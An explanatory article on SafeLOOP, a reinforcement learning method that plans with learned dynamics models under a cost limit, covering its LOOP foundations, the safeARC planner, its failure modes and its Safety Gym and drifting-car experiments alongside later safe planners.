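# SafeLOOP: Safe Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model

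## The safe learning problem and the LOOP algorithm

SafeLOOP is a reinforcement learning algorithm for tasks in which a robot should do its job as well as it can while keeping the harm it causes under a limit. Before each action, it simulates many short plans in a learned model of the environment, rejects those predicted to cause too much harm, and chooses among the rest by expected reward. Most of its method comes from LOOP (Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning), which plans in the same way but without a safety limit.

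Harshit Sikchi, Wenxuan Zhou and David Held developed LOOP and SafeLOOP at Carnegie Mellon University. They presented LOOP in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020 and posted a preprint on arXiv (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020). That first version had no safety constraint. They presented the finished paper, under the same title, at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in November 2021, and the proceedings came out in 2022 (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2022). SafeLOOP is the part of that paper that deals with safety.

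### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, $s$, takes an action, $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r(s,a)$. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the ordinary problem, the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

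Take a wheeled robot that must drive to a goal across a floor with hazards on it. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, so if the straight line through a hazard is quicker, reward alone gives it no reason to steer round. The designer could subtract a penalty for each hazard, but would then have to guess an exchange rate between progress and danger. If the penalty is too small the robot drives straight through, and if it is too large the robot may learn to stay put. The usual way out is to keep the two apart. The environment supplies a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, say 1 for every step inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and the designer states how much of it is acceptable. The result is a constrained Markov decision process:

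$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_0$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $D$ the expected total cost and $d_0$ the limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A budget of this kind is weaker than a ban. Because $D$ is an average, a policy can meet a limit of 10 by avoiding the hazards in nine runs and incurring a cost of 50 in the tenth (its average is 5, ignoring discounting). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers cost budgets alongside stricter methods such as shields, which block unsafe actions.

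### Looking a few steps ahead

LOOP combines two older approaches to the ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Model-free methods learn from experience which actions lead to high reward, without predicting how the environment will change. They rely on a value function, $V(s)$, a neural network that estimates the discounted future reward from a state $s$. A related function, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the same quantity given both the state and the first action $a$. Another network, the actor, learns to output actions with high estimated value. A model-free method is off-policy if it can learn from actions taken by a different policy, which lets it reuse old data many times.

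Model-based methods learn a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. LOOP trains an ensemble of five such networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the size of the difference indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Each network outputs a bell curve over the change in state, and the width of the curve can represent noise in the environment itself.

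With a model the agent can try out actions without taking them. LOOP's planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that maximises the H-step lookahead objective:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\Big[r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}+\gamma^{H}\,\hat V(s_H)\Big],\qquad r_i=r(s_i,a_i)$$

$\hat M$ is the learned model and $\hat V$ is the learned value function. The terms $r_0$ to $r_{H-1}$ are the predicted rewards over the $H$ simulated steps, and the last term, the terminal value, estimates the rewards after them.

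Without the last term, the planner ignores any reward beyond its horizon. If the way to the goal leads around a long wall, every eight-step plan that starts the detour loses reward, because the gain comes after the eighth step. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) showed this problem in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, the direct forerunner of LOOP, with a simulated humanoid lying on the floor. A planner with a short horizon quickly got it to sit up but could not find a way to improve on that. With a learned value function at the end of the plan and a bonus for exploring, the humanoid learned to stand. Planning further ahead is a poor substitute for the value function because, as Sikchi and colleagues point out in the workshop paper, the computation grows exponentially with the horizon and a learned model usually becomes less accurate the further it predicts.

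Sikchi (2022), in *Improving RL with lookahead*, gives two arguments for keeping the planner rather than letting the actor choose actions directly. The first is that an actor is only as good as the value function it learned from, and value functions are hard to train because they can diverge or settle on estimates that are far too high. A planner takes its first $H$ rewards from the model and uses the value function only for the rest. The second is that a new constraint is hard to add to a trained network, whereas a planner can check each candidate plan against it before the robot moves. SafeLOOP applies its cost limit during this check.

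### The training loop

LOOP begins with untrained networks and an empty replay buffer, which is a store of past experience. It then repeats the following steps.

1. The planner searches for a good sequence of $H$ actions from the current state.
2. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence and observes the reward and the next state.
3. It adds the transition (state, action, reward, next state) to the buffer.
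4. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard off-policy algorithm that also favours some randomness in the actor's choices, updates the actor and the value function on a random batch from the buffer.
5. Every 250 steps, the dynamics models train again on the buffer.

The agent executes only the first action of each plan and then plans again, which lets it correct for prediction errors at every step. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The unused actions, shifted by one step, give the next search a starting point.

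The actor never drives the robot by itself, in training or afterwards. It is there mainly for the fourth step. To update $Q$, Soft Actor-Critic compares its estimate for a stored transition with a target, which is in essence

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi_\phi(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi_\phi$ is the actor. Ideally $a'$ would be the planner's action, since the planner will be in charge at $s'$. But that would mean running a full search for every transition in every batch. The forerunner algorithm did run searches to compute its targets. When Sikchi and colleagues reimplemented it for a simulated running robot, 100,000 steps took about 84 hours on one graphics card, against about 7 hours for LOOP. They had no access to the original code, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the reason for the difference is plain enough: asking the actor for an action takes a single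 pass through a small network.

### Actor divergence and Actor Regularized Control

This shortcut creates a mismatch because the planner collects the data while the value function learns from the actor's actions, and the planner and actor may choose different actions. Sikchi and colleagues call this actor divergence. Suppose the actor would turn left at a junction where the planner always turns right. The buffer then contains no data on turning left, but the target above still uses $Q$'s estimate for that action. If the estimate is too high, nothing in the data corrects it, and each update passes the error back to earlier states.

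*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with six states to show how a planner can leave an overestimated value uncorrected. When it starts on the left side, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the best ending, so it never visits the other ending, whose value it overestimates. When it starts on the right side, it goes straight to that bad ending. A greedy policy would have visited the bad ending early and corrected the estimate.

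Lin and colleagues also measured the value function's error in TD-MPC2, a later algorithm that likewise combines a planner with a separately trained actor. The value function was off by 15% for a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, by 231% for a dog with 36, and by 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61. SafeLOOP's test robots have two controls each, so the hopping robot is the closest comparison. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe that even an unbiased estimate would measure slightly the wrong thing, because it gives the reward to expect if the actor took over at the end of the plan, and the actor is usually a weaker policy than the planner.

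LOOP's remedy is a planner named Actor Regularized Control, or ARC, which keeps its plans near the actor's proposals. In its general form, ARC looks for a probability distribution over plans that has the highest expected return while staying within a fixed distance of a starting distribution, the prior. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution has a simple shape:

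$$p_{\text{opt}}(\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{prior}}(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\eta\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a plan, $R(\tau)$ is its predicted return including the terminal value, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets the weight of return relative to closeness to the prior.

In practice ARC approximates this by sampling. It draws 100 candidate plans from a mixture of the actor's proposals and random variations on the previous step's plan. It runs each candidate through all five models, four times in each, and averages the returns. Then it averages the candidates, with weights that grow exponentially with average return, and moves its current plan a tenth of the way towards the result. After five rounds it outputs the plan.

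LOOP sets the actor's share of the mixture to 0.05 when it learns by interacting with the environment. The workshop version used nearly the same proportion with a different planner, the cross-entropy method, and a different off-policy algorithm, TD3. The prior therefore consists mostly of the planner's own last plan, so the mathematical guarantee of closeness to the prior ties the planner to the actor more loosely than the formula suggests. Still, this loose tie appears to be enough. When Sikchi and colleagues replaced ARC with an unconstrained search, the planner's actions moved further from the actor's, and learning on a simulated two-legged walker went badly. Raising the actor's share too far also did harm, since a planner that copies the actor cannot improve on it.

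Lin and colleagues object that any restriction on the planner must hurt exploration. They leave the planner free and train the actor to stay close to the planner's stored actions. This change to TD-MPC2 took fewer than ten lines of code and more than doubled its average return on a set of humanoid tasks. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) cite LOOP for the mismatch between planner and actor. They argue that aligning the two policies fixes only one part of the loop, and they also lower the terminal value where several value networks give different estimates of it.

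### The bound on lost reward

Everything LOOP plans with is approximate: the model, the value function and the search itself. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper limits how much reward the resulting policy can lose compared with the best possible policy, $\pi^*$:

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_{H,\hat V}}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\Big]$$

$$C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)=\epsilon_m\Big[H\gamma^H\,V_{\max}+R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}t\,\gamma^t\Big]$$

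- The value error $\epsilon_v$ is the largest gap, over all states, between the learned value and the true optimal value.
- The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- The planner error $\epsilon_p$ is the return lost because the search misses the best plan in the model.

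$R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the highest possible reward and value. The term $C$ grows with $t$ because prediction errors accumulate, and after $t$ steps the simulated state may be off by $t$ times $\epsilon_m$. Lowrey and colleagues had already proved the value-error part in 2018 for a planner with an accurate model, and *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a comparable bound for an approximate model and value function.

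With a discount of 0.99, SafeLOOP's horizon of $H=8$, and a perfect model and search, the bound is about 24 times the value error, since $0.99^8$ is about 0.923. For a one-step greedy policy, the corresponding bound is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the value error, or 198 times. The planner's bound is about eight times smaller because it uses the value function once every eight steps instead of at every step.

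Model error has a much larger effect on the bound. With rewards up to 1, and hence values up to 100, it adds about 19,800 times $\epsilon_m$, whatever the horizon. This is because the two parts of $C$ combine so that $H$ cancels out when $V_{\max}$ equals $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, as it does here. Suppose the value error is 0.4. The greedy bound is then 79, out of a possible loss of 100, and the planner's bound is lower only if the model error stays below about 0.0035. That is unrealistic in a deterministic simulator, because even a tiny error in the predicted next state gives a total variation distance of 1.

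So the theorem shows where errors enter but can't be used to predict how well LOOP will perform. In a corollary, Sikchi and colleagues relax the worst-case assumption by averaging the model error over the collected data and adding terms for how far the planner strays from that data. Their argument for accepting model error in place of value error is mainly practical. A dynamics model learns by ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer for every transition, while a value function learns from its own estimates. Lin and colleagues restated the theorem for a value function that learns through an actor, as LOOP's does. In their version, the multiplier on the value error rises from 24 to about 473,000 with the same discount and horizon.

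For simplicity, the proof also assumes that the agent carries out all $H$ actions before planning again, whereas LOOP replans at every step. The figure of 24 depends on this assumption. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that looking several steps ahead amounts to looking one step ahead with a better value function, namely the solution of a planning problem one step shorter. Solving that shorter problem exactly shrinks the value error by a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$. Putting the smaller error into the greedy bound gives $2\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 185 times the original value error and only 7% better than the greedy policy's 198. Replanning may still help in practice, since it corrects for model errors that this calculation ignores, but the eightfold improvement is proved only for an agent that completes each plan before making another.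 All of these bounds concern reward, and Theorem 1 sets no limit on the agent's cost.

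## How SafeLOOP plans under a cost limit

SafeLOOP keeps LOOP's training loop and changes only the planner. Soft Actor-Critic still trains the actor and the value function on reward alone.

### The constrained objective

In each state $s_t$, the planner that Sikchi and colleagues designed looks for a plan $\tau$ of $H$ actions that solves

$$\max_{\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\big[R_{H,\hat V}(s_t,\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\;\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{i}\,c\big(s^{(k)}_{t+i},a_{t+i}\big)\le d_0$$

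$R_{H,\hat V}$ is the lookahead return that LOOP maximises, $K$ is the number of models in the ensemble, and $s^{(k)}$ are the states that model $k$ predicts. The planner averages a plan's reward over the models, but uses the highest cost that any of them predicts.

The planner uses $d_0$ to cap the worst predicted cost of the next $H$ steps, whereas in the constrained Markov decision process $d_0$ capped the average cost of a whole run. The planner applies this limit to each plan separately and doesn't track the cost the robot has already incurred, so even a small allowance per plan can add up. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, calculate that with three-step plans and a limit of 1, an episode of 200 steps could contain about 70 violations.

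Sikchi and colleagues avoid this by aiming for zero cost within each plan. However, their objective allows a cost equal to the limit, while their pseudocode requires a cost below it. With $d_0=0$, the pseudocode would reject every plan, because a plan's cost can't be negative. An implementation has to accept equality or set the limit slightly above zero.

### The search for a safe plan

The search procedure, safeARC, adds a cost test to ARC. Sikchi and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier methods that build on the cross-entropy method, which draws random plans, keeps the best few, fits a new distribution to those and repeats. Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu's constrained cross-entropy method (2018) keeps a plan only if its cost is under the limit. Zuxin Liu and colleagues (2020) combined a search of this kind with an ensemble of learned models. SafeARC uses the same test, but weights the remaining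 plans exponentially, as ARC does.

In each round of the search, safeARC samples 100 plans and simulates each one 20 times across the ensemble, as ARC does. In the safety experiments the plans are eight actions long. The planner then takes these steps.

1. It averages the 20 returns to get the plan's reward score, $R_j$.
2. It adds up the discounted cost in each simulation and keeps the highest of the 20 totals as the plan's cost score, $C_j$.
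3. It counts the plans with $C_j<d_0$. If there are at least $m$ of them, it averages those plans, with weights proportional to $\exp(R_j/\eta)$, and ignores the others.
4. If fewer than $m$ plans pass, it averages all 100, with weights proportional to $\exp(-C_j/\eta)$. This fallback takes no account of reward.
5. It moves its current plan towards the new average in the same small step as ARC.

After eight rounds, where ARC has five, the robot executes the first action of the plan.

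One decision takes about 128,000 one-step predictions (100 plans × 20 simulations × 8 steps × 8 rounds). Sikchi and colleagues set the constant $\eta$ to 1 but list no value for $m$ among their settings.

The test uses the highest cost from 20 simulations, so it is strict about chance events as well as disagreement between models. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of hitting a hazard in each simulation, at a cost of 1. Its average cost is only 0.05, but if the simulations are independent, at least one of the 20 will include a collision about 64% of the time. The plan fails in those cases and passes in the other 36%.

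### A worked example

A small example with four plans, three models and one simulation per model shows how much the cost score matters. Let $d_0=1$, $m=2$ and $\eta=1$, and let the first action be a steering command between −1 and 1.

| Plan | First action | Average reward | Cost in each model | Highest cost | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | No |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
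| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| D | −0.5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | No |

Plans B and C pass, which is just enough. Their weights are $e^3\approx20.1$ and $e^2\approx7.4$, so the average first action is

$$\frac{20.1\times0.4+7.4\times0.1}{20.1+7.4}\approx0.32$$

Plan A has by far the highest reward, and two of the three models predict no cost for it. If the planner judged plans by their average cost, A would score 0.67 and pass. It would then take 84% of the weight, and the average first action would jump to about 0.81. One dissenting model is enough to prevent this. (OmniSafe, an open-source library with its own version of SafeLOOP, calculates the cost differently.)

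Now let $m=3$. Only two plans pass, so the planner uses the fallback, which considers all four plans and gives more weight to those with lower cost. B and C get 46% each, even though B earns more reward. A gets 6% and D gets 2%. The average first action is about 0.27.

In each case the current plan moves only a tenth of the way to the new average. If its first action was 0.6 before the round and the new average is 0.32, that action drops to about 0.57. If the average stayed the same, eight rounds would cover 57% of the distance.

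### Where the cost limit can fail

Theorem 1 bounds only the reward lost relative to the best policy without any safety constraint, and Sikchi and colleagues prove no similar bound for cost. The step of the proof that tracks how prediction errors accumulate would also apply to cost. With costs between 0 and 1, a horizon of eight and a discount of 0.99, the true expected cost of a fixed plan could exceed a model's prediction by up to about 27 times the model error. For an error of 0.01, that is a difference of about 0.27. This bound would cover only the eight simulated steps.

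Taking the highest cost predicted by the ensemble protects only against errors on which the models disagree. All five networks train on the same data, so if the robot has never driven on a wet floor, all five may predict normal grip there. Even the highest predicted cost would then be too low. In the worked example, plan A would have passed if the third model had made the same mistake as the other two.

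According to the pseudocode, the planner also doesn't simulate the final plan before carrying it out. That plan is an average of candidates it did simulate, blended with older plans. If half of the safe candidates pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into the pillar. Repeated rounds make this less likely, because each new average tends to pull the search to one side, but safeARC doesn't rule it out.

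The fallback favours lower-cost plans, but the robot executes the first step of the candidates' weighted average even if all of them are unsafe. The preference is fairly mild. With $\eta=1$, if 99 plans cost 2 and one costs 0, the safe plan gets about 7% of the total weight, since its weight before normalisation is 1 and each of the others has $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. SafeLOOP has no separate emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, for when the search finds no acceptable plan.

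### Danger beyond the planning horizon

All these failures could happen within the simulated steps. The terminal value estimates reward after step $H$, but the cost sum stops there, so the planner has no estimate of later costs.

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, for example, needs 40 metres and four seconds to stop. If each planned step lasts a tenth of a second, an eight-step plan covers 0.8 seconds, or 16 metres at full speed. When a hazard is 30 metres ahead, every plan has zero predicted cost, so the planner picks the one with the most reward and the vehicle keeps going, although it can no longer stop in time. When the hazard is 16 metres ahead, full-speed plans begin to have a predicted cost. A full-braking plan still has none, because it covers only 14.4 metres in eight steps, but the vehicle would go on to enter the hazard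 at about 15 metres per second.

The terminal value can even lead the robot towards such positions because it does not account for cost. Its estimate for a spot just in front of a hazard, with the goal on the other side, may include the reward for driving straight through the hazard.

The planning horizon needs to be longer than the time the robot takes to avoid a hazard, which depends on its speed, its brakes and the layout of the hazards. A short horizon is therefore less of a problem for a slower robot. In Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks, Sikchi and colleagues had the robot repeat each action five times, so eight planned steps covered 40 simulator steps.

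### Learned cost values in later planners

For reward, LOOP solves the same problem with a value function, and cost allows the same solution. A second network can learn $V_c(s)$, the discounted cost still to come from state $s$, and the planner can add it to the end of each plan:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i c(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})+\gamma^H\hat V_c(s_{t+H})$$

In the braking example, a well-trained cost value would be high for any state where the vehicle is moving fast near the hazard, so plans that lead to such states would have a high estimated cost while the vehicle still had room to stop.

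In *Safe DreamerV3*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) criticize planners like LOOP mainly for lacking such a term. In their view, these planners account for long-term reward but not long-term safety. Their own algorithm, SafeDreamer, learns one value function for reward and another for cost. One version of its planner uses the cost value to rank plans, subtracting the predicted long-run cost, times a multiplier, from the predicted return. The multiplier rises when the robot's actual episodes exceed the cost limit.

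Like SafeLOOP, this version decides which plans are admissible using only the cost within the horizon, which it scales up to the length of an episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, a horizon of 15 and a limit of 2, a plan passes if its simulated cost is below 0.03. The cost value affects only the ranking of the plans that pass. Its multiplier cannot exceed 0.1, so one unit of predicted future cost outweighs at most a tenth of a unit of reward. Huang and colleagues chose a limit of 2 for their image-based tasks because a trained cost model can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, so every plan might fail under a limit of zero. SafeLOOP has the same problem when its predicted costs are slightly above zero, because its target is zero cost per plan.

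Huang and colleagues include SafeLOOP in a comparison of features but did not run it in their experiments. Two related results come from their tests of a constrained cross-entropy planner that used the real simulator as its model and had no value function. The planner had trouble staying safe in two tasks with denser or moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon and lack of a cost value. Model error cannot have been the reason, since the planner had a perfect model. Searching too few plans might have contributed, because the computation needed to run the simulator limited the planner to 150 plans per round.

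The other result compares SafeDreamer's planner with and without the cost value and its multiplier. With them, the average cost per step during training was 33.3% lower. The planner without them is the study's closest match to SafeLOOP, because it also filters plans by their cost within the horizon and ranks them by reward. This is some evidence that SafeLOOP would benefit from a cost value too, although SafeDreamer uses a different kind of world model and learned these tasks from camera images.

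### Model error in SPOWL and SOOPER

Adding a cost value can stall learning when the cost limit is low, as Latyshev and colleagues found while developing SPOWL, a June 2025 planner built on TD-MPC2. They ran constrained cross-entropy planning with a fixed limit and varied what counted as cost. When they counted only the cost within a three-step horizon, the robot quickly learned to earn reward, but it stayed safe only with extremely small limits, which sharply cut its reward. When they added the cost value, low limits almost stopped learning. The policy is unsafe early in training, so the cost value is high everywhere and hardly any plan meets the limit. Higher limits let the robot learn, but violations rose steeply.

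SPOWL therefore has no fixed cost limit for its plans. It simulates several plans proposed by its policy, which it trains to keep cost low, and uses their average return and average cost as thresholds. A candidate plan must have at least that return and at most that cost. If no candidate meets both thresholds, SPOWL uses the policy's own plans. To calculate a plan's cost, SPOWL takes the highest prediction from an ensemble of cost models at each step, sums these predictions, and adds the learned cost value at the end of the plan.

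SPOWL is cautious in a different way from SafeLOOP. It uses an ensemble to predict costs but a single network to predict how the robot moves, so its worst case does not include disagreement about where the robot will end up. To guard against unreliable plans, SPOWL compares the plan's first action with the policy's action before acting. It chooses the plan only if the planned action's estimated long-run reward is no lower and its estimated long-run cost is no higher. Planning supplied over 60% of the actions in most of SPOWL's tests.

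On a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards, SPOWL reached a reward of 26.9 with a cost of 1.5 per episode after five million steps. TD-MPC2, which ignores cost, reached 27.5 with a cost of 52.3. Staying safe reduced reward more on a harder version with more obstacles, where SPOWL reached 13.7 with a cost of 4.8 and TD-MPC2 reached 27.4 with a cost of 179. Latyshev and colleagues did not test SafeLOOP, and they note that SPOWL can still violate constraints early in training, before it has learned a good policy.

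The early phase is the focus of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, requires a cautious policy from the start, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action it checks

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The sum is the cost the robot has incurred so far in this episode, and $d$ is the budget for the whole episode. $Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. SOOPER therefore checks whether the robot will still have a safe way out after the action, which SafeLOOP's eight-step check does not establish in the braking example. SOOPER also counts past cost, whereas SafeLOOP starts from zero with every plan.

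Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training episode, a guarantee SafeLOOP lacks. The proof needs three strong assumptions: the cautious policy is safe under every model of the environment that fits the initial knowledge, the dynamics are smooth with known constants, and the model's uncertainty estimates are wide enough to contain the true dynamics. In the practical version, those estimates come from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks, so an error that all the networks share would violate the third assumption. SafeLOOP's worst-case estimate would also miss such an error.

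In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SOOPER stayed within its cost budget throughout training. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy while meeting the constraint. They did not compare SOOPER with SafeLOOP. Such a comparison would have to account for different starting points, because Sikchi and colleagues began training from random networks, with no safe policy to fall back on.

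## The authors' experiments in simulation

Sikchi and colleagues tested SafeLOOP on three simulated driving tasks. In two, a robot must reach a goal on a floor with hazards, and in the third, a model car must drift round a circle without straying too far out. They trained each method five times from different random starting conditions and plotted the averages as learning curves. They gave no table of final rewards and costs for these tasks, so most of the findings are comparisons without exact values.

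### The tasks

The navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, come from Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019 in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, at a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears at a random place. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and begins with a new random layout, so the robot can't memorise a route. In PointGoal1 the robot has one control for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards. In CarGoal1 it has two separately driven wheels and needs to coordinate them even to go straight.

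Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, had already trained robots on these tasks with the standard observations, which contain 60 numbers for the first robot and 72 for the second. For SafeLOOP they cut the observation to 26 numbers covering the robot's motion and heading, the obstacles around it and the location of the goal. This presumably makes the dynamics model easier to train, since it has to predict every number in the observation. They also repeated each action five times, so an episode has only 200 decisions. The competing methods used the same action repeat, but it is less clear whether those methods also received the smaller observation. Because of these changes, the rewards aren't comparable with other published Safety Gym scores.

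The third task uses a simulated radio-controlled car, which earns reward for following a circle of radius 1 m at a set speed. It must stay within a circle of radius 1.2 m while it learns. The car observes six numbers that describe its position and velocity, and it controls its throttle and steering.

### The competing methods

On the navigation tasks, SafeLOOP competed with three model-free methods:

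- PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy on reward minus a multiple of the cost, and raises the multiple whenever the cost is over the limit.
- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization, 2017) changes the policy in small steps, and for each step calculates the best change that should keep the cost within the limit.
- LBPO (Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization), by the same three authors as SafeLOOP, adds a penalty that rises towards infinity as a policy change uses up the remaining cost allowance.

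On the car task the competitors were two planners:

- PETS (2018) plans with an ensemble of learned models but has no terminal value function, and it ignores cost.
- SafePETS is a version of PETS that Sikchi and colleagues modified to take account of safety.

### Results on the navigation tasks

SafeLOOP reached a higher reward than all three model-free methods with much less experience, and it found a low-cost policy sooner. Its average total cost settled below 10. Ray and colleagues allow a cost of 25 per episode in their benchmark, which corresponds to spending 2.5% of the time in hazards.

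The two figures may measure slightly different things. The benchmark adds up the cost of all 1,000 steps without discounting. Sikchi and colleagues call theirs an "average infinite horizon cost", and they don't say whether an action repeated for five steps can incur cost once or five times. If it counts once, a total of 10 could mean up to 50 steps inside hazards. Either way, the planner aimed for zero cost in every plan but still incurred some, so it must have met hazards that it failed to predict or could no longer avoid.

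It is also unclear how much faster SafeLOOP learned. Sikchi and colleagues describe it as "an order of magnitude" more sample-efficient when they introduce the method, and "orders of magnitude" faster when they report the results. If a competitor needs 10 million steps, the first description implies about a million for SafeLOOP and the second 100,000 or fewer. Sikchi repeated the larger claim in 2022 and added that SafeLOOP was safer than its competitors, whereas the claim in the paper's caption is "similar or better" safety.

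Some of SafeLOOP's speed-up probably comes from reusing old data rather than from planning. The three competitors are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data collected by the current policy. In both the Safety Gym benchmark and the LBPO experiments, they gathered 30,000 steps for each policy update and then discarded them. Ray and colleagues had predicted this kind of advantage, arguing that a model-free method without a replay buffer has to keep running into danger to learn about it.

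The experiments didn't include an off-policy method with a cost penalty, which would have shown how much planning helps beyond reusing data from the replay buffer. The nearest evidence comes from tasks without a safety constraint, where LOOP learned simulated walking and manipulation from much less data than Soft Actor-Critic alone. LOOP was also competitive with MBPO, then a leading model-based method, on most walking tasks and clearly better on manipulation.

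### Results on the car task

LOOP and SafeLOOP learned to drift, while PETS and safePETS did not. SafeLOOP earned more reward than safePETS and, according to Sikchi and colleagues, violated the constraint least often during training. They attribute the difference to the terminal value function, because drifting requires looking further ahead than the planning horizon.

The comparison with safePETS is better evidence for SafeLOOP's design than the navigation results, because safePETS also plans with learned models and takes account of safety. It isn't perfectly controlled, since PETS searches for plans differently and has no actor to propose them. The result also eases the worry that SafeLOOP's terminal value might draw the car towards danger, since SafeLOOP earned more reward on this task without an increase in violations.

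### The choice of competitors

Sikchi and colleagues explain that they compared SafeLOOP mostly with model-free methods because the literature lacked safe model-based ones. But they cite a safe model-based planner by Zuxin Liu and colleagues (2020) as a source for safeARC's cost test, and it was the obvious competitor for the navigation tasks. They didn't run safePETS there either, so the navigation results can't separate the benefit of SafeLOOP's particular design from that of planning with a model in general. (The OmniSafe benchmark later compared SafeLOOP with other safe planners.)

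The model-free baselines could also have been stronger. In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark, CPO exceeded its cost limit on almost every task. Averaged over 18 tasks, its excess cost was 59% of that of PPO, which has no cost constraint, while PPO-Lagrangian's was under 3%. Sikchi and colleagues left out TRPO-Lagrangian, another method in the benchmark, which applies the same adaptive penalty as PPO-Lagrangian to a different learning algorithm. On the nine easier tasks, which include PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's reward, compared with 35% for PPO-Lagrangian, and had slightly less excess cost.

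LBPO had a particular handicap. To treat all methods alike, Sikchi and colleagues started every one from random networks, but LBPO is designed to start from a policy that is already safe. Its penalty at the start of each update is

$$-\beta\log\hat\epsilon,\qquad \hat\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(d_0-D)$$

where $D$ is the current policy's expected cost, $d_0$ is the limit and $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. With a limit of 10, a discount of 0.99 and a random policy that costs 50, $\hat\epsilon$ is −0.4. A negative number has no real logarithm, so the formula doesn't work until some other rule has brought the cost down.

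Earlier in 2021 the same authors had tested the three methods with a safe starting policy, a limit of 25 and 20 million training steps. They counted how often the policy was over the limit during training:

| Method | PointGoal1: final reward | PointGoal1: unsafe policies | CarGoal1: final reward | CarGoal1: unsafe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 23.0 | 100% | 34.6 | 100% |
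| PPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 48% | 15.6 | 56% |
| CPO | 10.3 | 79% | 2.8 | 89% |
| LBPO | 11.1 | 4% | 13.0 | 3% |

LBPO was by far the safest of these methods during training when it started from a safe policy. In the comparison with SafeLOOP, it started without one. That was a reasonable choice if no safe policy is available, but we can learn little from the result about situations where an engineer can write a crude safe controller by hand.

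The earlier experiments also give reason to doubt that CPO is a good baseline. Sikchi and colleagues had tried a simple rule that maximises reward while the policy is within the cost limit and minimises cost while it is over. On CarGoal1 this rule got a reward of 17.2, six times as much as CPO, and 79% of its policies were unsafe, a slightly lower share than with CPO.

### The cost limits and the cost measure

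SafeLOOP limits the cost of each plan, while the model-free methods limit the cost of a whole run, so the same number would not be an equivalent limit for both. Sikchi and colleagues therefore ran SafeLOOP with its target of zero cost per plan and used the total cost it eventually reached as the limit for the model-free methods.

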